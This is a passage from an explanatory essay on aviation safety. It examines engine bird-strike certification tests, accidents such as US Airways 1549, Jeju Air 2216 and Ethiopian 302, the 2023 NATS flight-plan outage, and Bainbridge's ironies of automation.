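| **Small flock** | Sixteen of 85 g | Same as for the medium flock | Same as for the medium flock |
| **Core test (since 2023)** | One of 1.15 kg | 261 knots, lowest normal climb power | Be able to return to half of take-off thrust and run for 20 minutes |

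In the flock tests, all the birds have to enter the engine within about one second. Nobody may touch the throttle for the next two minutes, and the engine then has to run for another 18 minutes at a series of lower power settings. Passing the test gives some assurance that pilots who hit a flock after take-off could fly back to the airport.

The standard for a single large bird is more lenient than the one for a flock. An airliner can fly on one engine, so an engine that takes in one goose may stop, provided that it doesn't burst through its casing, catch fire or become impossible to shut down. A flock can hit both engines at once, which is a common-cause failure, and the aircraft then needs thrust from engines that have taken in birds.

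This reasoning has a gap, because some large birds also fly in flocks. The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards; Engine Bird Ingestion* (2007) partly addressed it by strengthening the requirements on flocking birds. Very large engines must now keep at least half their thrust after ingesting one bird of 1.85 to 2.5 kg. Engines with inlets smaller than 2.5 square metres, including those in the table, are exempt from this test.

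The rule has grown largely in response to accidents. In 1960 a Lockheed Electra flew into a flock of starlings as it left Boston, and 62 people died. The FAA's *Turbine Engine Bird Ingestion Standards*, a chart that sets the rules beside major accidents, shows no standard for swallowing birds until 1965. In 1976, after an accident involving a wide-bodied aircraft, the NTSB asked for tests with more birds, matching the numbers and sizes that engines were swallowing in service. The FAA sponsored an industry study in response but did not issue the rule on which the current version is based until 2000.

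### What a passed test shows

A pass shows that one engine, on one stand, survived one set of birds. To conclude that thousands of other engines will survive birds in the air, engineers have to assume that the test resembled a real strike in every relevant way. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance, and Downer argues that it affects every technological test. An engine on a wing differs slightly from one on a stand, as a white engine does from a blue one. Engineers control the speed and ignore the paint because they have a theory about what damages engines, but as with the 737 fuselage, that theory may leave something out.

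The choice of bird is one such judgement. The rule sets the bird's weight but not its species, so engineers often use chickens, which are cheap but which aircraft rarely hit. Two species of the same weight can differ in shape and density, which changes the "slice mass", roughly the amount of bird that each blade cuts off, and therefore the damage. After a cormorant wrecked an American Airlines engine in 2004, the airline's spokesperson said that a cormorant is meatier and has more bones than "a looser, watery bird".

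Critics also say the test uses too few birds. The rule calls for one small bird per 0.032 square metres of inlet, up to a maximum of 16, which an inlet of about half a square metre reaches. Without the limit, the engine in the table would have to take between 43 and 79 small birds. Downer mentions an MD-80 airliner that left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas and a Boeing 737 that left over 200 dead gulls at Daytona Beach. Some of those birds presumably hit the wings and fuselage, so the totals overstate how many entered any one engine, but a real flock can contain far more birds than the test uses.

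Critics also disputed the tests' speed. The cannon fired birds at about 200 knots, roughly the speed of an airliner near the runway, but critics wanted 250 knots, the usual speed limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster bird would do less harm, because 200 knots was more likely to put the highest stress on the weakest part of the blade. The Air Line Pilots Association called this an unproven assumption. In Downer's view, both sides ultimately rely on assumptions that nobody has tested or could test.

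Where the birds hit also matters. In the medium-flock test, engineers aim the largest bird at the core, the inner part of the engine that burns the fuel, and the next at the most vulnerable place on the front blades, which they identify beforehand by analysis or by testing components. If two birds hit the same blade and the engine fails, the FAA may call the event unrepresentative and allow a retest, even though a real flock could easily do the same thing. An engine that survives because the birds missed their targets may also have to repeat the test.

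Downer accepts that airliner engines regularly take in birds without trouble and that the safety record of modern air travel is indisputable, so his argument doesn't show that the tests are useless. It gives engineers a reason to expect that some difference between the test and a real flight will matter, but it doesn't show which of the countless differences to investigate. One of them became apparent in 2009, when an airliner hit a flock of geese over New York.

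### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 left LaGuardia Airport for Charlotte with 155 people on board. About two minutes later, it flew into Canada geese at 2,818 feet and each engine ingested at least two, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. The pilots landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the strike. Five people were seriously injured, and nobody died.

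NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) put the geese at about 3.6 kg each, twice the weight of the heaviest bird in the engine's certification tests. The engine type predated the 2000 rule. Under the previous standard, its makers had to show that it could take a volley of 0.7 kg birds with only a modest loss of thrust, and a single 1.8 kg bird without a dangerous failure. The investigators concluded that the number and size of the geese were well beyond even the standards in force by 2009.

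Damage to the cores caused the engines to lose power. A jet engine's fan pushes most of the air around the core. The core compresses the rest and burns fuel in it, which turns the fan. At least one goose went into each core and wrecked the parts inside. Each engine performed acceptably by the standard for a single large bird, since it lost power without bursting, but both lost power at once.

The pilots turned to the airline's checklist for the failure of both engines, the closest one they had. Its designers had assumed that both engines would fail at cruising altitude, where pilots would have many minutes to restart them and prepare for a landing. The crew ran out of time during the first of the checklist's three parts and never reached the later steps for preparing to land on water. The NTSB thought that the pilots would have been more likely to finish a checklist written for low altitude.

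The pilots spent much of their limited time trying to restart engines that could not be restarted. They could see that the engines had lost thrust, but no instrument showed that the cores were damaged beyond recovery. In Leveson's terms, their model of the process was wrong because the feedback was incomplete. The NTSB's report listed diagnosing engine damage in flight as one of the safety issues.

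Investigators used a flight simulator to test whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. Pilots who turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed landed successfully in 8 of 15 attempts. But these pilots knew what was about to happen, so they did not need time to recognise the problem or decide where to go. In a single, more realistic trial, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back to LaGuardia and did not reach the runway. One trial is weak evidence about the exact odds, but missing a runway in New York would also have endangered people on the ground. The NTSB judged that choosing the river "provided the highest probability that the accident would be survivable".

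The pilots' skill was only part of the reason everyone survived. The NTSB also credited the cabin crew, who got people out quickly, and the rescuers, who were close by and came at once. The investigators attributed the success largely to fortunate circumstances. The water was calm, visibility was good, and the aircraft happened to carry inflatable slides that doubled as rafts, although the flight to Charlotte did not require them. The landing tore open the rear of the fuselage and made the two rear rafts unusable, so the outcome could have been much worse with fewer boats nearby.

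They also criticised the certification of aircraft for landing on water, which had the same problem of relevance. It assumed an easier landing than the pilots had to make, because it did not take into account the difficulty of controlling the landing without engine power, or in high winds and swell. The captain was so busy that he had trouble holding the speed he wanted, which added to the damage.

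### The test added in 2023

After the accident, the NTSB asked the FAA to run the flock test at the lowest fan speed pilots would use in a climb, instead of at full power. An advisory group of regulators and manufacturers studied the problem. The FAA's *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023) explains why the existing test put too little strain on the core.

A bird that enters the engine first hits the spinning fan, which throws it outwards, away from the core. Wider blades throw the bird further because they stay in contact with it for longer. Contact also lasts longer when the aircraft is slow, and a faster fan throws the bird harder. The test used full take-off power, so the fan protected the core well. In a climb, pilots often reduce power while the aircraft gains speed, so more of the bird reaches the core. Flight 1549's fans were turning at about 82% when the aircraft hit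 the geese, well below the maximum take-off setting.

Engineers had been aiming the largest medium bird at the core since 2000, but this did not guarantee that much of it went in. Fan blades had also become wider since the early days of the test, which protects the core better at take-off but makes the take-off test less informative about what happens when a bird does get in. Remains found in the core afterwards do not prove that much of the bird entered it, since a bird that hits the edge of the inlet can leave traces there too. The FAA says that engineers cannot accurately measure during a certification test how much of the bird entered the core.

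In the new test, engineers fire one bird at 261 knots into an engine running at its lowest normal climb power, aiming at the part of the fan that will send the most material into the core. Nobody touches the throttle for the first minute. Thrust may fall below half of its take-off level in that time, but moving the throttle must then bring it back to half. If analysis or testing shows that the fan would throw the whole bird clear of the core, engineers must still test what happens when a bird enters it, this time at 209 knots and the low power that pilots use to approach a runway.

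General Electric asked the FAA to exempt the largest engines, pointing out that the industry's data from 1999 to 2009 contained no case in which a bird in the core of such an engine had caused a loss of power. The FAA refused because the engines had not flown enough in those ten years for this to prove much. Aircraft with engines of that size made fewer than 2 million flights a year, compared with 12 to 20 million for aircraft with engines of the size on Flight 1549.

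The new test would not have covered the geese of 2009. An engine of that size has to take one bird of 1.15 kg, less than a third of the weight of one goose. A lighter bird can partly make up for this with speed, because the energy of an impact is ½*mv*², where *m* is the bird's mass and *v* its speed relative to the engine:

| | Mass | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New core test** | 1.15 kg | 261 knots | About 10,400 joules |
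| **Lightest large flocking bird in the rule** | 1.85 kg | 200 knots | About 9,800 joules |
| **One goose, Flight 1549** | About 3.6 kg | About 240 knots | About 27,000 joules |

The NTSB had also asked the FAA to consider extending the large flocking bird test to smaller engines. The advisory group concluded that the new test would serve the same purpose because its bird carries a similar amount of energy, as the first two rows show. But a goose carried more than two and a half times as much, and each engine had taken in at least two geese. An engine that passes the new test should cope better with gulls or ducks during a climb. It might also keep more power after hitting something heavier, but the test does not establish that.

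The change will also take a long time to reach most aircraft, because it covers only engines whose makers applied for certification after the rule took effect in June 2023. The FAA confirmed that it does not cover the CFM International LEAP, a common engine on new airliners that is built at a rate of nearly 3,000 a year. The agency estimated benefits of $73.7 million and costs of $64 million over 27 years, in present value at a 7% discount rate. A requirement to survive several geese would cost far more. Downer compares demanding engines that can withstand flocks of geese to making everyone drive a tank because cars crash. He thinks no such engine could be nearly as efficient as modern ones.

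The new rule also casts doubt on Downer's claim that the dispute over speed rested on untestable assumptions. Models from at least three manufacturers predicted how much of a bird would enter the core, and for a given engine design, speed had the greatest influence on that amount. The critics were right that testing at higher speeds mattered, at least for the core. The FAA could still be right that 200 knots is worse for the fan blades, and it kept that speed for the large birds. The two sides had partly been arguing about different parts of the engine. Downer's caution still applies to the models, because engineers cannot accurately measure how much of a bird enters the core during a certification test.

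### Jeju Air Flight 2216

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 from Bangkok hit birds while trying to land at Muan in South Korea. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died. The published timeline, which Мой ГОРОД's *Пассажирский самолет столкнулся с птицами при посадке* sets out, covers about nine minutes:

1. At 8:54 controllers cleared the flight to land. A few minutes later they warned the pilots about birds.
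2. At 8:58:11 the pilots discussed a flock below them. Seconds later they gave up the landing and began to climb, and the aircraft hit the birds.
3. Both engines kept running but vibrated. Flames and thick black smoke came out of the right one.
4. At 8:58:45 the pilots shut down the left engine.
5. At 8:58:50 both flight recorders stopped, with the aircraft about 150 metres up.
6. At 8:58:56 the pilots declared an emergency. They then asked to land from the opposite direction.
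7. At about 9:02 the aircraft touched down on its belly, about 1.2 km along the runway, with its landing gear still up. It slid off the far end and at 9:02:57 hit a concrete structure that held navigation equipment.

Investigators found feathers and blood in both engines and identified the birds as Baikal teal, small ducks that spend the winter in Korea. These ducks usually rest on water by day and fly out to feed around dusk, so a flock over the runway just before nine in the morning was unusual. A teal weighs about half a kilogram, less than the medium birds in the American test, so its weight alone would not exceed the standard. The number of birds in the flock might have exceeded it.

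The most sensitive part of the case is why the left engine was shut down. In July 2025 the investigators told bereaved families that the right engine had suffered more damage and that the pilots had shut down the left one. The families objected that this blamed the pilots before anyone outside the investigation could see the evidence. If the pilots meant to shut down the burning engine, they chose the wrong one. However, birds had entered the left engine too, and the recorders missed the last four minutes, so it's hard to judge what either engine could still have done. It is also disputed why the landing gear was up.

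The evidence about why the landing killed so many people is stronger. The structure at the end of the runway supported a localizer, an antenna that helps pilots line up with the runway. In March 2025 the investigators asked a Korean institute of structural engineers to model the crash without the structure. KBS World's *Crash de Jeju Air* reports that in the simulation the aircraft slid for about 770 metres and stopped without enough force to cause serious injuries. According to KBS World, the engineers also found that the aircraft would have broken through a weaker structure, again without serious injuries. The investigators had these results in August 2025 but did not publish them. Kim Eun-hye, a member of parliament, released them in January 2026.

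The simulation depends on assumptions about the ground and the strength of the fuselage, and nobody can repeat the landing to check them. Published accounts also disagree on the distance, which Up in the Sky's *Ministerie geeft toe* (2026) puts at 630 metres. But the argument against the concrete does not depend on the simulation, because the structure stood 199 metres beyond the runway and anything within 240 metres was supposed to break when an aircraft hit it. The transport ministry long insisted that the structure was legal. In January 2026 it conceded that the structure did not meet the safety standard and that the airport should have replaced it during improvement work in 2020.

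Origo's *179-en haltak meg a repülőgép-balesetben, súlyos szabálytalanságot tárt fel a vizsgálat* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on Reuters, reports that South Korea's state auditors later found that the ministry had chosen the 2.4-metre concrete bank at Muan to save money and had not properly checked the rules. They also found that it had approved 14 localizer installations at eight airports that would not break on impact as they should. For up to 22 years, officials had signed permits and inspection reports that wrongly described these installations as compliant, which was a latent condition in Reason's terms.

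Flight 1549 and Flight 2216 both hit birds that damaged both engines, and the pilots had only a few minutes to land. Flight 1549 came down on calm water with boats close by, while Flight 2216 slid into concrete. The engine tests are meant to lower the chance that a bird strike disables an aircraft, which is part of *p* in the formula for expected harm. Rafts and breakable structures reduce *h*, the harm that follows. They work whatever caused the emergency, so nobody has to predict the species or size of the flock.

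By the end of November 2026 the investigators had not published their final report, which is due by June 2027. They planned to brief the families on their factual findings by the end of the year, according to SBS's *제주항공 참사 조사 결과 연내 보고…한 총리 "유족과 소통"*. 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026) reported that police sought the indictments in August 2026. According to 프레시안's *무안공항 참사 유가족 "책임 다하지 않는 정부는 기념할 자격 없다"*, police had recommended charges against 34 people in all, but prosecutors were waiting for the investigators and had not charged anyone. The families still want answers about bird control at the airport, possible defects in the aircraft, the pilots' actions and the conduct of the authorities.

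The delay matters for safety as well as for the families. The fault in the concrete structures is clear, so airlines and regulators can already replace them, but they cannot do much about the engine shutdown until they know whether it came from a mistake, a confusing display or damage that left the pilots with no good choice.

### A safety device that let in smoke

Bird strikes have also exposed a hazard in a device that protects aircraft from damaged engines. If a bird breaks a fan blade in the CFM International LEAP-1B, the engine used on the Boeing 737 MAX, the fan becomes unbalanced and shakes violently. A load reduction device then lets the fan move more freely, so less of the vibration reaches the rest of the aircraft.

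When the device operates, it can damage the engine's oil system. According to Virginia Business, oil can then leak into the hot engine and produce smoke. Airliners draw their cabin air from the engines, so the smoke can go straight into the cockpit or the cabin. This happened after two bird strikes on Southwest Airlines aircraft in 2023, at Havana in March and at New Orleans in December.

A bird entered the left engine of Flight 554, the New Orleans aircraft, shortly after take-off. According to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Warns of Smoke Risk on Boeing 737 MAX*, the smoke in the cockpit was so thick that the captain struggled to see the instruments. The bird strike had caused two emergencies, but the pilots returned and landed safely. A bird may also have started the events that led to the fatal crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, although that crash involved a sensor and flight-control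 software, not this device.

In June 2025 the NTSB made five recommendations, which appear in NTSB's *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines*:

- The FAA should urgently make sure that airlines tell their 737 MAX pilots about the smoke and what to do if it appears.
- Boeing should work with CFM to finish and certify software that prevents or limits the smoke.
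- CFM should work with Boeing on the same software.
- American and European regulators should require airlines to install it once it is ready.
- American, European and Chinese regulators should find out whether two related engines have the same problem and require a remedy if they do.

The software would close a valve in the air supply sooner than a pilot probably would. This would reduce the smoke and give the pilots one less task. Mexico Business News' *NTSB Calls for LEAP-1B Fixes; Boeing Plans Update by 1Q26* (2025) reported that Boeing planned the update for early 2026. The FAA told FlightGlobal that it agreed with the recommendations and had already warned airlines about the smoke.

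The case supports Perrow's distrust of added safeguards, but it fits Leveson's account even better because the device worked as intended and the danger came from its effect on the oil and air systems. Removing the device would not necessarily make the aircraft safer, since severe vibration could also endanger a flight. Regulators certified the engine in 2016, but the smoke problem became widely known only after the 2023 strikes. Neither strike killed anyone, so engineers had a chance to correct the design before it contributed to a crash.

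## What investigations show about automation given unexpected input

The device that let smoke into two Southwest aircraft worked as its designers intended. Software can cause harm in the same way when it follows its instructions exactly but receives an input that is wrong or that nobody planned for. This happened, or seems to have happened, in the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, the sudden pitch-down of a JetBlue Airbus in 2025 and the 2023 failure of Britain's flight-planning system.

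### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 bound for Nairobi crashed about six minutes after it began its take-off from Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died.

The trouble began with a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. A 737 has one such sensor on each side of the nose, a small vane that swivels in the airflow. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the left sensor began giving false readings just after lift-off. It soon showed 74.5 degrees, while the right one showed about 15.

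The false angle caused errors in several systems at once. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and his displays showed an airspeed and altitude that were too low. When he engaged the autopilot, it lowered the nose to reach a minimum speed that the computers had miscalculated. The autopilot disconnected itself after 32 seconds.

The pilots were now flying by hand. A function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) operated only when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and the angle of attack was above a threshold. It tilted the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on their control wheels, but if the angle still read high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

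MCAS activated four times. The stabilizer setting was 4.6 units before the first activation. The neutral setting is 4 units, and lower settings push the nose down.

| Start (UTC) | What MCAS did | What the pilots did | Setting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **05:40:00** | Pushed the nose down for 9 seconds | Pulled back with a force of about 90 pounds, then used the switches for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
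| **05:40:22** | Pushed the nose down for about 7 seconds | Used the switches for 9 seconds, then cut the power to the stabilizer's motor | 2.3 |
| **05:40:43** | Sent a command that had no effect | Kept pulling and tried to move the stabilizer by hand | 2.3 |
| **05:43:21** | Pushed the nose down for about 5 seconds, after the power had come back on | Kept pulling | 1.0 |

MCAS did not compare the two sensors. On this flight it used only the left one, although the right one was working and the two readings differed by as much as 59 degrees. Other equipment on the same aircraft made a similar comparison. Seven seconds after the readings diverged, guidance bars disappeared from both pilots' displays because the left and right computers gave conflicting values for where the nose should point.

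The pilots' response was partly right. Within 40 seconds of the first activation, the first officer suggested cutting the power to the stabilizer's motor, and the captain agreed. This stopped MCAS, but it left the stabilizer tilted nose-down and disabled the switches that could have tilted it back. The first officer tried to move the stabilizer with the hand wheel and reported that this was not working. The aircraft was flying at about 340 knots, the top of its permitted range, and at such speeds the air pushes so hard on the tail that the wheel is very difficult to turn.

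The aircraft was flying that fast because the engines had stayed near take-off power. The computer that normally commands the automatic throttle had detected that the left and right airspeeds disagreed and had stopped sending valid commands. The pilots received no alert, and the only sign was a display that kept showing "ARM" instead of changing to "N1" as it normally would.

After two and a half minutes of pulling on the columns, the pilots apparently restored the power. They used the switches only twice, briefly, before MCAS acted for the last time. The recordings end 23 seconds later, with the nose more than 40 degrees below the horizon.

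The same fault had already contributed to the crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, which killed 189 people. Boeing responded by telling airlines about MCAS, but it had not changed the software when Flight 302 took off four months later. After Flight 302 crashed, American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Boeing rewrote MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It now acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and it cannot tilt the stabilizer further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

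### The dispute over the broken sensor

The investigators still disagree about what went wrong with the sensor. The Ethiopian investigators concluded that electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production made the sensor's heater fail, which led to the false readings. The NTSB (2023) replied that the evidence did not support this. It found that the sensor's vane had broken off after something hit it, most likely a bird, and said that the Ethiopian investigators had left the NTSB's evidence out of their final report.

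An anti-ice warning that lit up four seconds after the readings diverged fits both accounts. The pilots later traced it to the left vane. A failed heater would cause such a warning, but so would a blow that tore off the vane, since the heater would probably go with it. The French investigation agency, whose laboratory read the flight recorders, also refers to a "rupture" of the vane. Its opinion carries some weight because neither the airline nor the aircraft's manufacturer was French.

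All three agencies agree that MCAS contributed to the crash. France's BEA (2023) objected mainly to the Ethiopian analysis of the crew, especially their actions before MCAS first activated. The NTSB also thought the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human performance.

The cause of the sensor failure hardly matters for the design of MCAS, because comparing the two sensors guards against a bird strike as well as bad wiring. AirInsight, an aviation news site, quotes the Ethiopian investigators' view that, without the sensor failure, MCAS would have remained a hidden threat until some other cause exposed it. The dispute over the cause does matter for preventing sensor failures, because inspecting wiring doesn't prevent bird strikes.

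### JetBlue Flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when it pitched down without any command from its pilots. It lost only about 100 feet, according to the NTSB's factual account, which the independent index NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the pilots diverted to Tampa.

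According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the aircraft pitched down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. This probably happened while control was passing between the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that make it pitch and roll. JetBlue reported a fault in ELAC 2 and replaced the computer, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*.

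Four weeks later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls needed. AirInsight reported that the weakness affected one type of ELAC running software version L104.

Radiation can corrupt a computer's data through a single event upset, in which one particle strikes a chip and changes a stored bit. In an eight-bit number, one changed bit can turn 2 into 130. If a flight computer accepts the wrong value, it may move the elevators when it shouldn't. Engineers usually guard against this by storing extra bits that reveal errors or by having several computers compare their results.

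According to Airbus, the bad input was a corrupted number in the computer's own memory, and the computer lacked a safeguard that should have caught it. The immediate repair for most aircraft was to return to an earlier version of the software, which suggests that the earlier version handled corrupted data better. European and American regulators required the repair on the day of Airbus's announcement.

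The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 1,000 older jets would have to stay on the ground until they got new hardware. But within days, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the work, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

The NTSB has not confirmed that radiation caused the upset. Its factual account mentions Airbus's concern about the design of the ELAC software, which it calls a possible contributing factor, but does not mention radiation. The investigation was still open when *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) examined the upset for system-safety readers.

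Some commentators reject the solar explanation outright, including Visual Approach in *A320 groundings there was no solar flare*. The newsletter is not reliable on every detail. For instance, it reports that the pilots took manual control, whereas the BEA credits the autopilot with the correction. It could still be right that no solar flare was involved, but that would not rule out a software fault, because cosmic rays from outside the solar system reach aircraft at all times and can also change a bit. The problem would then be somewhat worse than Airbus's wording suggests, since the danger would not be limited to days when the sun is unusually active.

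Examiners may be unable to settle the question from the aircraft itself, because a changed bit, unlike a crack in a fan blade, usually leaves no physical damage. They can irradiate the same hardware running the same software in a laboratory and see whether it fails in the same way, but that would show only that radiation could have caused the upset. The recall was still a sensible precaution, since most aircraft needed only a short software change and the fault could lead to a loss of control over the elevators.

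### The flight plan with two waypoints called DVL

On 28 August 2023, a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris stopped the system that processes flight plans for British air traffic control. NATS, the company that runs the system, had used it since 2018 to process more than 15 million plans without this problem.

Before an aircraft enters British airspace, its plan goes through Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. Eurocontrol converts the plan to a standard format and adds extra waypoints, which are named positions along the route. The British system then has to work out where the aircraft will enter and leave the country's airspace. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) sets out what it did with the plan for Paris:

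1. It correctly identified a waypoint called APSOV as the place where the aircraft would enter.
2. It considered SITET as the exit, but rejected it because Eurocontrol had added that waypoint and it was not in the airline's original plan.
3. It rejected ETRAT for the same reason.
4. It then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. DVL did appear in the original plan, so the system accepted it.

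The DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. The system had therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave Britain long before it arrived. It was programmed to stop when it produced an impossible result like this, so that controllers would not receive corrupt data. The backup system took over, received the same plan, made the same mistake and stopped too. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

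The two systems were in different rooms and had separate power supplies and data feeds, which protected them against a fire or a broken cable. But they ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so a single software error could make both fail.

More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, so duplicates alone would have caused trouble much earlier. The failure also required that:

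- the two waypoints lay on either side of British airspace, with the later one close to the exit;
- only the earlier one appeared in the airline's original plan;
- the real exit point was missing from that plan.

The same flight had operated on other days without this combination, because its exact route varied.

Yet NATS had foreseen the general problem and had asked in its design document for a system that could handle duplicate waypoints. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, found the coding more complex than expected and left out the necessary rule, which would have made the software ignore any matching waypoint from before the aircraft entered British airspace. Neither company's tests revealed the omission.

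The review panel also thought that the system should have been able to set aside a plan it could not process and continue with the rest. NATS disagreed, arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty, and that stopping would at least bring an engineer to investigate. This is a reasonable argument for stopping the main system, but a weaker one for giving the same plan to the backup. Frequentis Comsoft conceded in discussion that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented this.

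### Four hours to find one flight plan

With both systems down, staff had to type flight plans in by hand. They could enter about 60 an hour, compared with the usual 700 to 800 in a busy period. Controllers had data for the next four hours, but it became less accurate as aircraft changed speed or route. NATS therefore limited traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00 and to 30 an hour by 13:00.

Restarting the system did not help. The computer that delivered the plans kept each one at the front of a queue until the system confirmed that it had finished processing it. The system never confirmed the Paris flight's plan, so every time engineers restored the connection, the same plan arrived and stopped the system again.

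NATS has four levels of engineering support. The engineers on site each covered 50 to 60 systems and did not know this one in detail. Because it was a public holiday, a specialist was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the building after remote repairs failed. More than three hours passed before anyone asked for a design expert, who did not recognise the fault message. After more than four hours, NATS contacted Frequentis Comsoft, whose engineers identified the solution in about 30 minutes.

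The solution was to move the plan to another queue, where it would stay until someone released it. NATS later added filters to keep the same combination of waypoints from reaching the system. NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03, but airlines needed days to get their aircraft, crews and passengers to the right places.

The failure affected over 700,000 people. Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* breaks this down into about 300,000 people with cancelled flights, 95,000 with delays of more than three hours and 300,000 with shorter delays. The panel estimated that the failure cost £75 million to £100 million in total, including £65 million for airlines. No safety incidents were reported as a direct result, so stopping the system achieved its main purpose.

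### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described many of these difficulties 40 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge argued that designers who regard people as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate, which are often rare and difficult. Automation also takes over the routine work that would have taught operators to handle these tasks.

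Her argument, which is mainly about industrial plants, begins with the loss of skill. Someone who used to control a plant by hand but now only watches it gradually becomes an inexperienced operator. A fault may require unusual actions, so the person taking over needs more skill than on a normal day.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what is happening, which takes time to form. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over must act without this preparation.

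People also cannot be relied on to watch until they are needed. Experiments on vigilance had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a display where almost nothing happened. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. Since no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, she recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses.

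The British failure fits her account best. Staff normally typed in only the few plans that the system rejected. The control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for this, and staff at the other centre, Prestwick, had not been trained to enter complete plans. Because the system had been reliable, engineers had also had few opportunities to learn how it failed.

Better practice would not have removed the whole delay, which also came from the holiday roster, rigid rules about when to call for more help, poor documentation and trouble verifying the specialist's password. NATS estimated that handling 80% of the normal load by hand during the busiest seven months would take about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year. At the panel's estimate of what the outage cost, this would pay for itself only if it prevented a similar one every seven to nine years. NATS also expected that so much typing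 would introduce dangerous errors, and the panel agreed that a full manual replacement was not justified.

Flight 302 supports only part of Bainbridge's argument, her point about people who take over without a clear picture of the situation. The pilots took over from an autopilot that had been following false data, and they had to make sense of contradictory warnings while pulling hard on the controls. The recordings ended only five minutes after the first false reading.

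There is less evidence that automation had eroded the crew's skills. The captain had flown 8,122 hours, though only 103 on the 737 MAX, and had done well in recent simulator checks. The first officer had flown only 361 hours, so his problem may have been inexperience, though he was the one who suggested cutting the power. If the NTSB and the BEA are right that the crew's earlier actions mattered, the case may be closer to Bainbridge's account than the Ethiopian report suggests.

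MCAS also differed from most of the automation she discussed, because it intervened while the pilots were flying by hand. Two of her less famous remarks apply more directly. She warned that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble. She also wanted automatic systems to fail in an obvious way, but the throttle on Flight 302 stopped receiving valid commands without any alert.

On JetBlue Flight 1230, the autopilot corrected the pitch-down before the pilots would have had much time to understand it. Bainbridge would probably have approved, because she thought that failures lasting only seconds needed a reliable automatic response. If designers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

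### What one investigation can establish

A single investigation can prove that a failure is possible. The investigation into the August 2023 outage, for example, showed that one valid flight plan could stop both of NATS's systems. An investigation can also explain the mechanism well enough for engineers to repair every copy of the same design, as they did with MCAS.

Careful investigators also correct early mistakes. Fortune first reported that nobody was hurt on the JetBlue flight, and Visual Approach reported 15 people injured, but the NTSB counted 22.

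A single case cannot show how often a failure will happen again. NATS knew that its system had processed 15 million flight plans before the one that stopped it, but the next such plan could have arrived a month later or not for decades. Investigators may also disagree about causes even when they have a detailed record. They had readings for every second of Flight 302 but could not agree whether a bird or a wiring fault started the accident sequence.

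The main weakness of an investigation is hindsight. Investigators know how the event ended, so they can pick out the one warning that mattered. The need to reduce power sooner on Flight 302 is clearer now than it was to the pilots. The captain's control column kept shaking to warn him that he was flying too slowly, even after another alarm had started to warn that he was flying too fast.

Investigators can limit hindsight by relying on what people had written down or experienced before the event. NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate waypoints, so the panel could fairly criticise both companies for not checking that it did. Testers could have worked from the written requirement and invented flight plans with duplicate codes in different places. The companies said that no test could reasonably have anticipated the exact circumstances of the Los Angeles flight, but testers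 did not need to anticipate them. Similarly, the Lion Air crash had already shown what one bad sensor could do to a plane with MCAS.

Other criticisms are harder to separate from hindsight. The Civil Aviation Authority had not audited any upgrades to the flight-planning system, largely because they changed little about how it worked and because the regulator judged, correctly, that a failure was unlikely to endanger aircraft. After the outage, the panel recommended that the regulator give more weight to lost airspace capacity when choosing which systems to audit. That seems sensible for a system whose failure cost up to £100 million, but the regulator had only two engineering inspectors dedicated to this work, and the panel's investigation could not show which of NATS's other systems needed the inspectors' attention more.

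## How rare a failure statistics can show

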